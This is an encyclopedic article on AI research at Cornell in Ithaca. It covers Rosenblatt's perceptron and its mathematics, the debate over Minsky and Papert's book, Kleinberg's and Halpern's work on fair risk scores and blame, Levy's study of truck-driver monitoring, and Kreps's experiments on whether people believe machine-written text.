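# Ithaca, New York: AI research and the student AI alignment scene at Cornell University

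## Cornell's Ithaca campus and Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron

Ithaca is a small city in upstate New York and home to Cornell University's main campus. Artificial intelligence (AI) research there dates to 1959, when the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt started a programme on learning machines alongside one he already ran at a Cornell laboratory in Buffalo. Later work in Ithaca includes formal studies of fairness and blame, research on surveillance at work, and experiments on machine-written text. Until July 2026, Cornell also hosted arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review. A Cornell student club works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals and values that people intend.

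Most computing research on the campus is done in the Cornell Ann S. Bowers College of Computing and Information Science, which includes the departments of computer science, information science, and statistics and data science. Cornell's computer science department, founded in 1965, was one of the first in the world. The university combined it with related fields in a single faculty in 1999 and made that faculty a college in 2020. Sorin Lerner, who came from the University of California, San Diego, has been dean since November 2025. The campus also houses the Center for Advanced Computing, which began in 1985 as one of the National Science Foundation's five original supercomputer centres.

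The Cornell AI Initiative spans the university's colleges. *Cornell launches AI fellows initiative backed by $1.25 million donor gift* (2026), from the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, reports that Provost Kavita Bala and Thorsten Joachims, vice provost for AI strategy, lead the university's AI team. The $1.25 million gift will pay for six to eight early-career fellows a year, who will apply AI to Cornell's own administration. *Cornell plans free AI accounts and research training in two-year pilot* (2026), from the same site, describes a programme for researchers that is also about using AI rather than studying it. Participants form small groups by discipline, or join one at an existing centre, to try out AI tools and agree on standards for their field, including when not to use AI.

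Cornell has a graduate campus (Cornell Tech) and a medical school (Weill Cornell Medicine) in New York City. The Bowers College runs graduate programmes in both Ithaca and New York City, so a Cornell address on an AI paper does not necessarily mean the work was done in Ithaca. Rosenblatt built the famous perceptron machine in Buffalo, though people often credit it to "Cornell".

### Rosenblatt's machine

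Rosenblatt earned his bachelor's degree and doctorate at Cornell, then joined the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo. He was interested in the brain, and in *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) he asked how a nervous system senses information, in what form it stores that information, and how the stored information affects recognition and behaviour. He left the first question to physiologists. For the other two, he proposed a network of simple units loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit adds up the signals it receives and sends one on if the sum exceeds a threshold.

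This arrangement is a neural network. It stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers that set how much each signal counts. To train the network, someone shows it an example and compares its output with the right answer, and a fixed rule then adjusts the weights. This way, nobody has to write down what distinguishes an E from other letters. A perceptron is a classifier that works this way. It adds up weighted inputs, outputs yes if the sum passes a threshold, and changes its weights after each mistake.

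Rosenblatt recounted in *Research Trends* that the laboratory had worked on the idea for over a year when the Office of Naval Research began to support it in July 1957. The first perceptron was a program on an IBM 704 computer. The hardware version, the Mark I, followed in 1959. *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) describes three kinds of unit in the machine.

- Sensory units: 400 photocells in a 20 × 20 grid, the machine's "retina". Each could feed up to 40 association units, through wiring that the builders chose at random.
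- Association units: 512 of them, which reached the response plugboard in 64 groups of eight. Each switched on when enough of its photocells saw light.
- Response units: eight, each with an output of 0 or 1, which together gave the machine's answer.

Training changed only the connections from association units to response units. A small motor set the weight of each connection by turning an electrical control. Hay and colleagues instructed operators to clear the memory before a new experiment by turning a reset switch and waiting until the motors fell silent, and wrote that about ten minutes "should be sufficient". The operator could then train the machine by forcing the right response while a pattern was in view or by correcting its errors. The operator could also let the machine sort patterns into its own classes.

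In simulations that Rosenblatt published in 1960, a perceptron with 1,000 association units learned to tell X from E without error after 20 training images, with the letters shifted and tilted by up to 30 degrees. Telling E from F was harder, and accuracy was a little above 80% after 60 images. At the laboratory, Murray (1961), in *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation*, reported first trials of the Mark I on the kind of task that interested military analysts.

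The work in Ithaca came second. In the preface to *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt (1962) dated the Navy's support for the Ithaca programme from September 1959. His group there built Tobermory, a perceptron for speech named after an eavesdropping cat in a story by Saki. It filled a room and had 1,000 association units, 12 response units and 12,000 adjustable weights. It could tell apart pairs of syllables from a variety of speakers, but by the time the group finished it in 1967, an ordinary digital computer could simulate a perceptron faster. By then Rosenblatt had turned to experiments on memory in rats. He died in a boating accident in 1971, on his 43rd birthday.

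### How a perceptron learns

Take a single unit with two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1. It has a weight for each input, w1 and w2, and a bias b, which does the work of the threshold. The unit answers yes (1) if w1x1 + w2x2 + b > 0, and no (0) otherwise. Write y for the right answer and ŷ for the unit's answer. The learning rule is

w ← w + η(y − ŷ)x

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step, and the bias counts as a weight on an extra input that is always 1. When the answer is right, y − ŷ is zero and nothing changes. If the unit wrongly says no, the rule adds the inputs to the weights, and the sum for that case goes up. If it wrongly says yes, the rule subtracts them.

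Suppose the unit is to learn OR, which is yes when at least one input is 1. Let η be 1, start with every weight at 0, and go through the cases in the order (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1), over and over. The unit makes four mistakes:

| Pass | Case | Sum | Answer | Right answer | New w1, w2, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0,1) | 0 | no | yes | 0, 1, 1 |
| 2 | (0,0) | 1 | yes | no | 0, 1, 0 |
| 2 | (1,0) | 0 | no | yes | 1, 1, 1 |
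| 3 | (0,0) | 1 | yes | no | 1, 1, 0 |

From then on, the perceptron outputs yes exactly when x1 + x2 > 0, which is OR, and its weights stop changing. The second correction undid part of the first, and the fourth undid part of the third, so it is not obvious that the process has to end.

The perceptron convergence theorem guarantees that it does if some line separates the yes cases from the no cases (or a plane for three inputs, and its equivalent for more). Albert Novikoff gave a short proof in 1962. Let u be a set of weights of length 1 that separates the cases with a margin γ, so that every yes case has a sum of at least γ and every no case a sum of at most −γ. Let R be the length of the longest input, counting the constant 1. With η = 1 and a start from zero, each correction moves the weights at least γ further in the direction of u. It also adds at most R² to their squared length, because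 it changes the input's sum in the opposite direction from the wrong answer. After M mistakes the weights are therefore at least Mγ long and at most R√M long, so M ≤ (R/γ)². For OR the bound is 27, and the run above made four mistakes.

The guarantee covers only the training examples, not how the unit will do on new cases. If no line separates the examples, the weights never stop changing.

### What one unit cannot compute

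The standard example of such a failure is exclusive or (XOR), which is yes when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. Put the four cases into the unit's formula and they give four requirements:

- (0,0) must give no: b ≤ 0
- (1,0) must give yes: w1 + b > 0
- (0,1) must give yes: w2 + b > 0
- (1,1) must give no: w1 + w2 + b ≤ 0

Adding the second and third requirements gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0, so w1 + w2 + b > −b. Since b ≤ 0, −b is at least 0, so w1 + w2 + b must be positive, which contradicts the fourth requirement. No choice of weights meets all the requirements, so training cannot find one.

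Adding a hidden unit between the inputs and the output fixes this. If the hidden unit switches on only when both inputs are 1, and its output is h, then x1 + x2 − 2h > 0 is XOR. The Mark I also had a middle layer, made of association units, and Rosenblatt proved that a perceptron with enough of them can represent any classification of its examples. But the middle layer was fixed and random, so it would include the right unit only by luck or by having a great many units. The perceptron rule corrects only the last set of weights when the output is wrong, and no one had a rule for training the middle layer.

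Researchers knew early that single-layer networks had limits. Olazaran (1991) points out in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* that J. K. Hawkins used XOR to show these limits in a 1961 review. Hawkins also wrote that nobody had found a general way to teach the intermediate layers.

### The dispute with Minsky and Papert

By then the perceptron was notorious. At a press event in Washington in July 1958, the Navy announced its support and Rosenblatt demonstrated the program on the IBM 704. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". In the demonstration, the program only had to identify whether a square was on the left or the right of a field, and it got 97 of 100 trials right. Olazaran notes that it grouped figures by how much they overlapped on the retina, not by shape, and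 would have failed to tell squares from triangles of about the same size scattered over both sides.

Some of the hype about the perceptron was Rosenblatt's own. In 1959 he wrote of a machine "capable of having original ideas". But in his 1962 book he complained that the press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", and he listed fifteen open problems. He called two of them the most baffling. One was how to separate a figure from its background. Unlike newspaper readers, readers of the technical work would have known the perceptron's limits.

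Marvin Minsky, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had attended the same high school as Rosenblatt and argued with him at conferences. Minsky had given up on neural networks and favoured symbolic AI, which programs a machine to reason with explicit symbols and rules. In 1969 he and the mathematician Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*. Its theorems go beyond the XOR result that people often remember it for proving. They concern perceptrons in which each association unit takes input from a limited number of retinal points. The largest number of points connected to any one unit is the perceptron's order.

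The first main theorem is about parity, meaning whether the number of lit points is odd. XOR is parity for two points. Suppose a perceptron of order k computes parity correctly on a retina of n points. Parity depends only on how many points are lit, so averaging the perceptron over every rearrangement of the points gives another correct perceptron, whose sum depends only on m, the number of lit points. That sum is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. It has to change sign at every step from m = 0 to m = n, so its degree must be at least n. At least one association unit must therefore take input from the entire retina. Minsky and Papert also proved that deciding whether a figure is connected requires an order that grows without limit as the retina grows.

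These results do not contradict Rosenblatt's, because his theorem put no limit on the association units. His colleague H. D. Block objected in a review that the book dealt with "a severely limited class of machines". That is a fair criticism of the title, but networks with only local connections were the kind people could afford to build, and the approach was appealing because it combined many small local answers into a global one.

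Minsky and Papert had no theorem about networks with several trainable layers, though they knew that such networks could compute XOR. They judged that extending perceptrons to several layers would be "sterile", and in 1971 they wrote that "virtually nothing is known" about what networks with a hidden layer can compute.

Researchers were leaving the field before the book appeared, so the dates do not fit the popular story that the book killed the field's funding. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford, one of the strongest, had moved to adaptive antennas and filters by the mid-1960s. Widrow told Olazaran that the group moved because it had "tried, and tried, and tried" to train multilayer networks and never managed it. A group at the Stanford Research Institute also left for symbolic AI and robotics. Olazaran considers the book the final "push" in a crisis already well under way.

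The book therefore did not start the decline, but Minsky and Papert may still have contributed to it. Minsky had been making the same arguments since the late 1950s, and Charles Rosen of the Stanford Research Institute remembered that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". Funding was part of the motive. Papert wrote in 1988 that he and Minsky had thought money and effort were being wasted on neural networks. The Pentagon's research agency ARPA had millions of dollars to spend, compared with tens of thousands at the Navy office, and by the mid-1960s the head of ARPA's computing office preferred the symbolic approach. In a later article Olazaran traced the official verdict, that neural networks had to be abandoned, to the rise of symbolic AI and its need for legitimacy. This seems broadly right, though his witnesses were speaking in 1989, when neural networks were back in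 fashion and researchers who had lost out in the 1960s had reason to feel vindicated.

Neural networks were back because of backpropagation, a method for training hidden layers that David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made widely known in 1986. It replaces the hard threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the output. The method then works backwards from the output layer to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A small network trained this way learns XOR. In the 1988 edition of their book, Minsky and Papert held that little of significance had changed since 1969 and predicted that the method would not scale up. That prediction was wrong, as today's language models, which learn to predict text, have billions of weights trained by backpropagation.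 Minsky and Papert's theorems still hold for the machines they defined. The perceptron convergence theorem does not carry over to networks with hidden layers, because backpropagation can settle on weights that still get some of the training examples wrong even when better weights exist.

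## Algorithms that judge and monitor people: Jon Kleinberg, Joseph Halpern and Karen Levy

Since about 2000, several Cornell researchers have studied the effects of programs that classify people or make decisions that injure them. One of them, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, developed a method in the 1990s for ranking web pages by their links. It was a forerunner of EigenBench, a test in which language models evaluate one another.

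### Fair risk scores

A court deciding whether to release a defendant may use a risk score, an estimate of the chance of a new arrest. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica argued that one such tool, COMPAS, was biased. Among defendants with no later arrest, Black defendants were more likely than white ones to have a high-risk label. Among those with a later arrest, white defendants were more likely to have a low-risk label. Defenders of COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of arrest for both races. Both sides had their facts right, and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this kind of conflict is almost unavoidable. They considered three conditions:

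- Calibration within groups: in each group, 80% of the people who score 0.8 turn out to have the outcome, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome get the same average score in each group.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome get the same average score in each group.

A score can meet all three only if the groups have the same base rate (the share of people with the outcome) or if prediction is perfect. Take two groups of 100 people and a tool that gives only two scores:

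| Group | Score 0.8 | Score 0.2 | Average score, with outcome | Average score, without outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 people, 40 with outcome | 50 people, 10 with outcome | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| B | 20 people, 16 with outcome | 80 people, 16 with outcome | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The tool is calibrated in both groups, but people who have the outcome get an average score of (40 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.2)/50 = 0.68 in A and (16 × 0.8 + 16 × 0.2)/32 = 0.50 in B. People who don't have the outcome also get higher scores on average in A than in B.

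A better tool could not meet all three conditions for these groups unless it predicted perfectly. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of people with the outcome, which is 50 in A and 32 in B. Let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average for everyone else, and suppose both are the same in the two groups. Then 50x + 50y = 50 in A, and 68x + 32y = 32 in B. The first equation gives y = 1 − x, and substituting this into the second gives 36x = 0. So x is 0 and y is 1, which is perfect prediction. Even coming close to meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The theorem also applies to scores that people assign by hand.

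The main reply is that one can choose which condition matters. Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend any condition over the others, but the philosopher Brian Hedden argued for calibration in 2021. In his example, which fits the table above, everyone carries a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads, and that number is their score. Nobody could predict better or treat anyone more fairly, yet the averages are still 0.68 and 0.50.

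It seems right that unequal averages do not by themselves show that anyone was treated unfairly. But arrests depend partly on where the police patrol, so a score can be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still reproduce that pattern. Giving up calibration also creates a problem, because a judge who knows that a score of 0.8 means different things for different groups has a reason to read the scores by race.

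### Judges and algorithms in bail decisions

The theorem leaves open whether a score is better than the judge it advises. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues tested this on several hundred thousand arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm to predict who would fail to appear in court, the only risk judges were supposed to consider under New York law. The algorithm used the charge and the defendant's record and age, but not race.

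Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear in court. In one simulation, following the algorithm cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more failures to appear. The algorithm could achieve such gains while also reducing racial disparities.

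Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. A judge may have jailed someone for a good reason that is not in the data, such as how the person behaved in the courtroom. In that case, the behavior of released defendants with similar records is a poor guide to what the jailed person would have done.

Kleinberg and his coauthors got around this by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others, though they see similar defendants. They started with the people whom lenient judges released, whose outcomes are all known, and had the algorithm jail the riskiest of them until its release rate matched that of a stricter judge. The algorithm did better than the stricter judges. This comparison needs no guesses about jailed defendants, but it only tests the algorithm's choice of whom else to jail. The 24.7% and 41.9% figures also involve releasing people whom judges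 had jailed, so they depend on estimates of what those people would have done.

A court could try to improve on both the judge and the algorithm by combining their predictions, but this is risky even if both are calibrated. In 2024 Kleinberg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg proved that any fixed rule for combining them will sometimes do worse than the less accurate of the two, unless it essentially always follows the same one. It is safer for one to step in only when the other has made an obvious error.

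### Many employers, one algorithm

In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, so their errors coincide. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that this can leave every employer with worse hires, even when the algorithm is better than the people it replaces.

In the model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. A firm can use its own human evaluator, or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives every firm that uses it the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available.

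Here is a small case. Three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. Rankings contain random errors: each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking 0.5 times as likely for a human evaluator and 0.46 times as likely for the algorithm. The algorithm therefore puts the best candidate first 59.8% of the time, against 57.1% for a human. The average value of a firm's hire is then:

| The firm uses | Rival uses a human | Rival uses the algorithm |
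|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does. So both use it, and both end up with 1.236 instead of the 1.241 they would get from human evaluators. The firm that hires second bears the loss, because it has to take the runner-up in the shared ranking, whereas its own evaluator would give it a fresh opinion on who is best among the people left. If the algorithm were much more accurate, the gain in accuracy would make up for this loss.

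The loss here is under half a percent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, a Cornell paper by Robert Kleinberg (Jon's brother), Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), gives a limit on the loss for any number of firms and sources of advice. When no firm can gain by switching its source, the hires are worth at least half of what the best possible choice of sources would give. The proof compares the two arrangements. If earlier firms have already hired people who make up half the value of the best arrangement, the bound holds at once. Otherwise, at least half of that value is still available to firms that switch to the sources they would use in the best arrangement. Since no firm gains by switching, their current hires must already be worth at least that much.

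The result assumes that each source is more likely than not to put any two candidates in the right order, so the bound can fail if the sources share a strong bias. The paper calls the answer "rather reassuring", though a loss of half would still be large. The result also counts only value to employers, not what happens to an applicant whom the shared algorithm ranks low.

Different language models often make the same errors, so using a variety of them may not solve the problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues, most of them at Cornell, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors,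 even when they came from different companies. Some of the agreement may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real résumés. Twenty firms each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for the same job, and interviewed them. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently at random. But some of these applicants may have been a poor fit for the job, and firms have a fixed number of jobs to fill. When the simulation took that into account, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better if all firms used one model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from.

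In *Monocultural Biases* (2026), Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona traced much of the agreement to post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training raised the share of applicants rejected by all ten models from 5.6% to 17.3%. It also made the models better at matching skills to jobs, but 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants. The models were open and fairly small, with at most 35 billion parameters.

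Real hiring data show a milder effect. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied 4.2 million applications that a single vendor, pymetrics, screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Of the people who applied to ten positions, the vendor's algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than expected by chance. Yet every applicant would have passed the screen for at least one of the 1,746 positions. These algorithms scored how applicants played online games, so the study isn't evidence about language models.

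### Halpern on cause, responsibility and blame

When an automated decision injures someone, a court may have to decide what caused the injury and who is to blame. Joseph Halpern tried to define "cause" and "blame" exactly. He came to Cornell in 1996, helped set up arXiv's computer science section, and died in Ithaca in February 2026. The Cornell Daily Sun's *'A Renaissance Man'* (2026) quotes a biography in which he recalled telling economists that his subject was one "mainly studied by philosophers".

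Under the usual counterfactual test, A caused B if B would not have happened without A. The test fails when there is a backup. For example, Suzy throws a rock and breaks a bottle, but if she had not, Billy would have thrown his own rock and broken it. Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl wrote such stories as equations. Here, the bottle breaks if either Suzy or Billy throws, and Billy throws only if Suzy does not. Halpern and Pearl's version of the test can hold some facts fixed, such as the fact that Billy did not throw. With that fixed, the bottle would have stayed whole without Suzy's throw, so her throw was a cause.

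Causes can also matter to different degrees. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern defined an act's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the act becomes decisive. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote could change the result, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, k is 0 and each majority voter has responsibility 1. The degrees need not add up to 1. In engineering, *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) applies a version of this measure to machine failures, using sampling to estimate the degrees because exact calculation is too slow.

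Chockler and Halpern defined a person's blame as their expected responsibility, averaged over the situations that seemed possible before they acted. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets, but none of them knows which. The marksman with that rifle has responsibility 1 and the others 0, but if each thinks all ten rifles are equally likely, everyone's blame is 1/10. A doctor who had no idea that a drug was dangerous gets no blame for a death it causes. A lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known, and blame based on that knowledge would be high. The definition works with either what the doctor believed or what the doctor should have believed, so the court has to choose which to use.

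Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, also considered what else the person could have done. They based blame on how much less likely the outcome would have been if the person had acted differently, and reduced it if acting differently would have required a large sacrifice. Someone who could have saved a stranger only by dying therefore gets little blame.

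Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, applied this approach to an automated car. The car detects a stationary vehicle ahead and is 8 seconds from hitting it. Its maker assumes that a driver needs 10 seconds to take over, so instead of alerting the driver, Bob, the car steers into the safety fence, which injures him. Hitting the vehicle would have injured him much more. His outcome can be scored as 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the vehicle.

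Under their definition, an act harms Bob if it causes him to end up below some default level and worse off than he could have been. If the default is being unhurt, the turn into the fence harmed him, because he would be unhurt if we removed the turn but held fixed the fact that the car did not hit the vehicle. But the turn did not *strictly* harm him, because without it he would actually have hit the vehicle. The maker can therefore argue that the harm was justified. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have swerved to safety. If we add that option to the model and accept his claim about his driving, the car did strictly harm him.

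The definitions give an answer once someone has fixed the equations, the options and the default, but they do not determine whether "alert the driver" belongs among the options, whether Bob would have escaped, or what he was entitled to expect. Blame also depends on what the maker believed. If it believed that an alert gave Bob a 10% chance of avoiding injury, at no extra cost, the maker's degree of blameworthiness for his injury is 0.1. That does not mean an alert was the better choice, since it might also have brought a 90% chance of the worse crash.

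Richens, Beard and Thompson (*Counterfactual harm*, 2022) objected that this definition of harm is too permissive, since an act can cause a bad outcome without being harmful. They instead compared what someone did with a default action. Beckers and colleagues answered with the example of a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug to which the patient has a rare, terrible reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor did no harm, which seems wrong. Under either definition, someone has to choose a default, and much of the dispute about a real crash would be about that choice.

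### Levy on monitoring truck drivers

In Bob's case, the carmaker wrote the list of options. Kleinberg's and Halpern's models likewise assume that someone has already decided what to predict and who may act on the answer. The sociologist and lawyer Karen Levy studied who gains power from such arrangements. She was on Cornell's information science faculty when her book on truck drivers came out in 2022.

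Levy became interested in trucking as a graduate student, after a radio broadcast, according to Mechanical Dolphin's *Scripturient Interview* (2023). To research *Data Driven*, she went to trade shows, law offices and truck-stop bars. American rules generally limit drivers to 11 hours at the wheel within a 14-hour working day, to prevent crashes caused by fatigue. Drivers used to record their hours on paper and often falsified them. In December 2017 the federal government began requiring electronic logging devices, which are wired into the truck and record when it moves.

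Supply chain researchers Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller compared small trucking companies with large ones, most of which had electronic logs before the mandate. Small companies broke the hours rules less often after the mandate, but their crashes did not fall, and unsafe driving such as speeding increased. This was not an experiment, and small companies differ from large ones in other ways, but drivers' pay and hours offer a plausible explanation. Most long-haul drivers earn by the mile, and the 14-hour clock keeps running while they wait, often unpaid, at a warehouse. Drivers who can no longer adjust the log have a reason to make up the time on the road.

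Levy, too, attributes the falsified logs to pay. Drivers broke the rules because they could not earn a living otherwise. The devices left that problem in place but changed the relationship between drivers and their employers. Companies added their own monitoring to the equipment the government required. A dispatcher who can see that a driver has two legal hours left can press the driver to use them, even if the driver is tired. A rule meant to protect drivers from overwork gave their employers a new means of control, though Levy also found drivers who resisted it.

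Levy argues that truckers' experience is an early sign of what surveillance and AI will do in other workplaces, as Boston University's *New Surveillance Technologies 'Change the Dignity of Work'* reports. The law professor Ari Waldman agrees, and points out in *Surveilling Truckers and the Future of the Workplace* (2023) that employers can now track people in home offices too. The comparison has limits, because the government required truckers' tracking devices for road safety, and most office monitoring has no such mandate.

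On AI at work, Levy concludes that regulators should ask why workers break a rule before automating its enforcement, and should consider who else will use the data. Trucking companies already use cameras that check drivers' faces for signs of fatigue. Even if such a system were calibrated for every group of drivers, a dispatcher could still use its score to keep a tired driver on the road. To reduce fatigue, Levy would first have drivers paid for the hours they spend waiting.

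## Machine-written text: Sarah Kreps's experiments, arXiv and Cornell's own rules

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, began testing in 2019 whether people believe text written by a language model. She was mainly concerned with propaganda and fake mail to politicians. Machine-written text is now easy to produce, and it has become a practical problem for arXiv, which Cornell ran for 25 years, and for the university's own instructors. Legislators, moderators and teachers all used to treat competent writing as a sign that someone had worked on it.

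### Fake news stories from GPT-2

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first withheld the largest version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news. Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, tested that fear in three survey experiments. OpenAI, where Brundage worked, gave the team early access to the model.

In the first experiment, Kreps and her coauthors gave GPT-2 the first one or two sentences of a New York Times story about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and the model wrote the rest. They tried three sizes of the model, the largest with 1.5 billion weights, and recruited about 500 people for each through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each person read one story and rated how credible it was.

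In the first round, according to OpenAI, 83% of readers found the original story credible, and 72% of one group found a synthetic version credible. About 125 people read each story in that round, and with groups of that size, a gap of 11 percentage points is close to the smallest that can be distinguished from chance. The largest model scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, and the smallest of the three scored 6.07. OpenAI cited those scores when it released the full model in November 2019.

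Kreps and colleagues concluded that people are "largely incapable of distinguishing" machine-written text from human text. But they asked readers whether a story was credible, not who wrote it, and credibility judgments can depend on many things besides authorship. The synthetic stories also had help, since each opened with genuine sentences from the Times and the researchers discarded the worst outputs, including one that turned into a recipe for Easter cake. They reasoned that a real propagandist would do the same.

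The selection was less strict than its description suggests. The appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* gives two examples of errors that were meant to rule a story out: a congressional committee that does not exist, and the statement that "DPRK" is the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. Both appear in the stories that the appendix lists as the smallest model's entries in the experiment.

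The second experiment, with 1,506 people, used stories about a caravan of migrants heading for the United States. Some people read an original from HuffPost, the Associated Press or Fox News. Others read a GPT-2 story with a left, centre or right slant, with or without a disclaimer. People's party loyalties affected how credible they found a story, but reading it did little to change their views on policy. More than half the participants had a college degree, compared with about a third of American adults, and Democrats outnumbered Republicans.

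### Letters to state legislators

In 2020 Kreps and Douglas Kriner, another Cornell political scientist, ran a field experiment with GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. The kind of fraud they had in mind had already happened in 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission asked the public to comment on its plans for net neutrality. An organised campaign on one side generated more than 8 million comments, and a single student on the other side generated 7 million. Kreps and Kriner recount in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that the government caught this because only 6% of the 21.7 million comments were unique. A language model could make such fraud harder to detect by making every message different.

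Undergraduates wrote letters arguing for the left-wing and right-wing positions on six issues, and GPT-3 wrote new ones using the students' letters as examples. A program then sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators, alternating between student and GPT-3 letters. Kreps and Kriner compared the reply rates, reasoning that a busy office would ignore a message that looked robotic.

Legislators replied to 17.3% of the human letters and 15.4% of the machine-written ones, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can't tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*. The reply rates were almost identical for letters on gun control and health. Machine-written letters got slightly more replies on education, though the difference could be chance, and fewer on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, by about four percentage points at most.

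Overall, the machine-written letters got about one-ninth fewer replies than the human-written ones, a small loss for a sender who can produce thousands of them. But a reply is weak evidence that an office believed a constituent wrote the letter, since it may send a stock answer to anything that resembles constituent mail. The letters may have been handled as routine, with no chance of influencing a vote. Some were recognizably machine-written, including one that began, "My name is Rebecca Johnson, and I am a single father raising a daughter."

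Both experiments are dated because they used models far weaker than current ones. Later studies have mostly strengthened the finding on credibility. Morgan Wack and colleagues studied a Russian propaganda site that began using AI to produce its articles. PsyPost reports that the site's range of topics nearly doubled after the change, and that 880 American adults found the later articles about as credible and persuasive as the earlier ones.

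The finding that machine-written text barely changes opinions has held up less well. In a 2024 study by Josh Goldstein and colleagues, 24% of American participants who read no article agreed with a set of propaganda claims, compared with 47% of those who read real propaganda articles and 44% of those who read GPT-3's versions. These articles argued for a claim, while the stories in Kreps's first experiment mostly reported events, which may explain much of the difference between the two studies' results.

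Chatbots can also persuade people in conversation. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, both at Cornell, worked with colleagues on an experiment before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The shift was modest but larger than researchers have usually found for political advertisements.

In 2023 Kreps and Kriner advised legislators to deal with fake mail by paying less attention to the volume of letters and more to polls and town meetings. They also hoped that software would be able to detect machine-written text, and that AI companies would add statistical watermarks to it. Their advice has aged better than those hopes, because it works even when nobody can tell whether a person or a machine wrote a letter.

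There is some evidence that doubt makes people turn to sources they trust. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, a field experiment with the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, some readers saw how hard it is to tell real images from AI-generated ones. Their trust in news fell, including in that newspaper. Yet their daily visits to its site rose by 2.5% right afterward, and five months later subscriber retention was 1.1% higher.

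### arXiv at Cornell

The physicist Paul Ginsparg started arXiv in 1991 at Los Alamos National Laboratory and brought it to Cornell when he moved there in 2001. The university library ran it for many years, and Cornell Tech later took it over. Cornell shared the costs with member libraries and the Simons Foundation, a private funder of science. On 1 July 2026 arXiv became an independent nonprofit, which can raise money from donors who would not give through a university. It holds nearly 3 million preprints, according to Physics Today.

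Volunteer moderators check that each paper uploaded to arXiv belongs in its category and is of scholarly interest. They do not referee it, so a paper on arXiv may be wrong. Someone posting in a field for the first time also needs an endorsement. Until January 2026, an email address at a university or research institute was enough. Now an established arXiv author in the field has to vouch for the newcomer (Library Learning Space, 2026). Ralph Wijers, who chaired arXiv's editorial council, described the change as a response to fraudulent submissions.

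Machine learning researchers came to depend on arXiv because conferences take months to review a paper, and by then others may have built on it or overtaken it. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer design behind today's language models, appeared on arXiv about six months before its conference presentation. AI safety researchers use arXiv for the same reason, and EigenBench also came out there.

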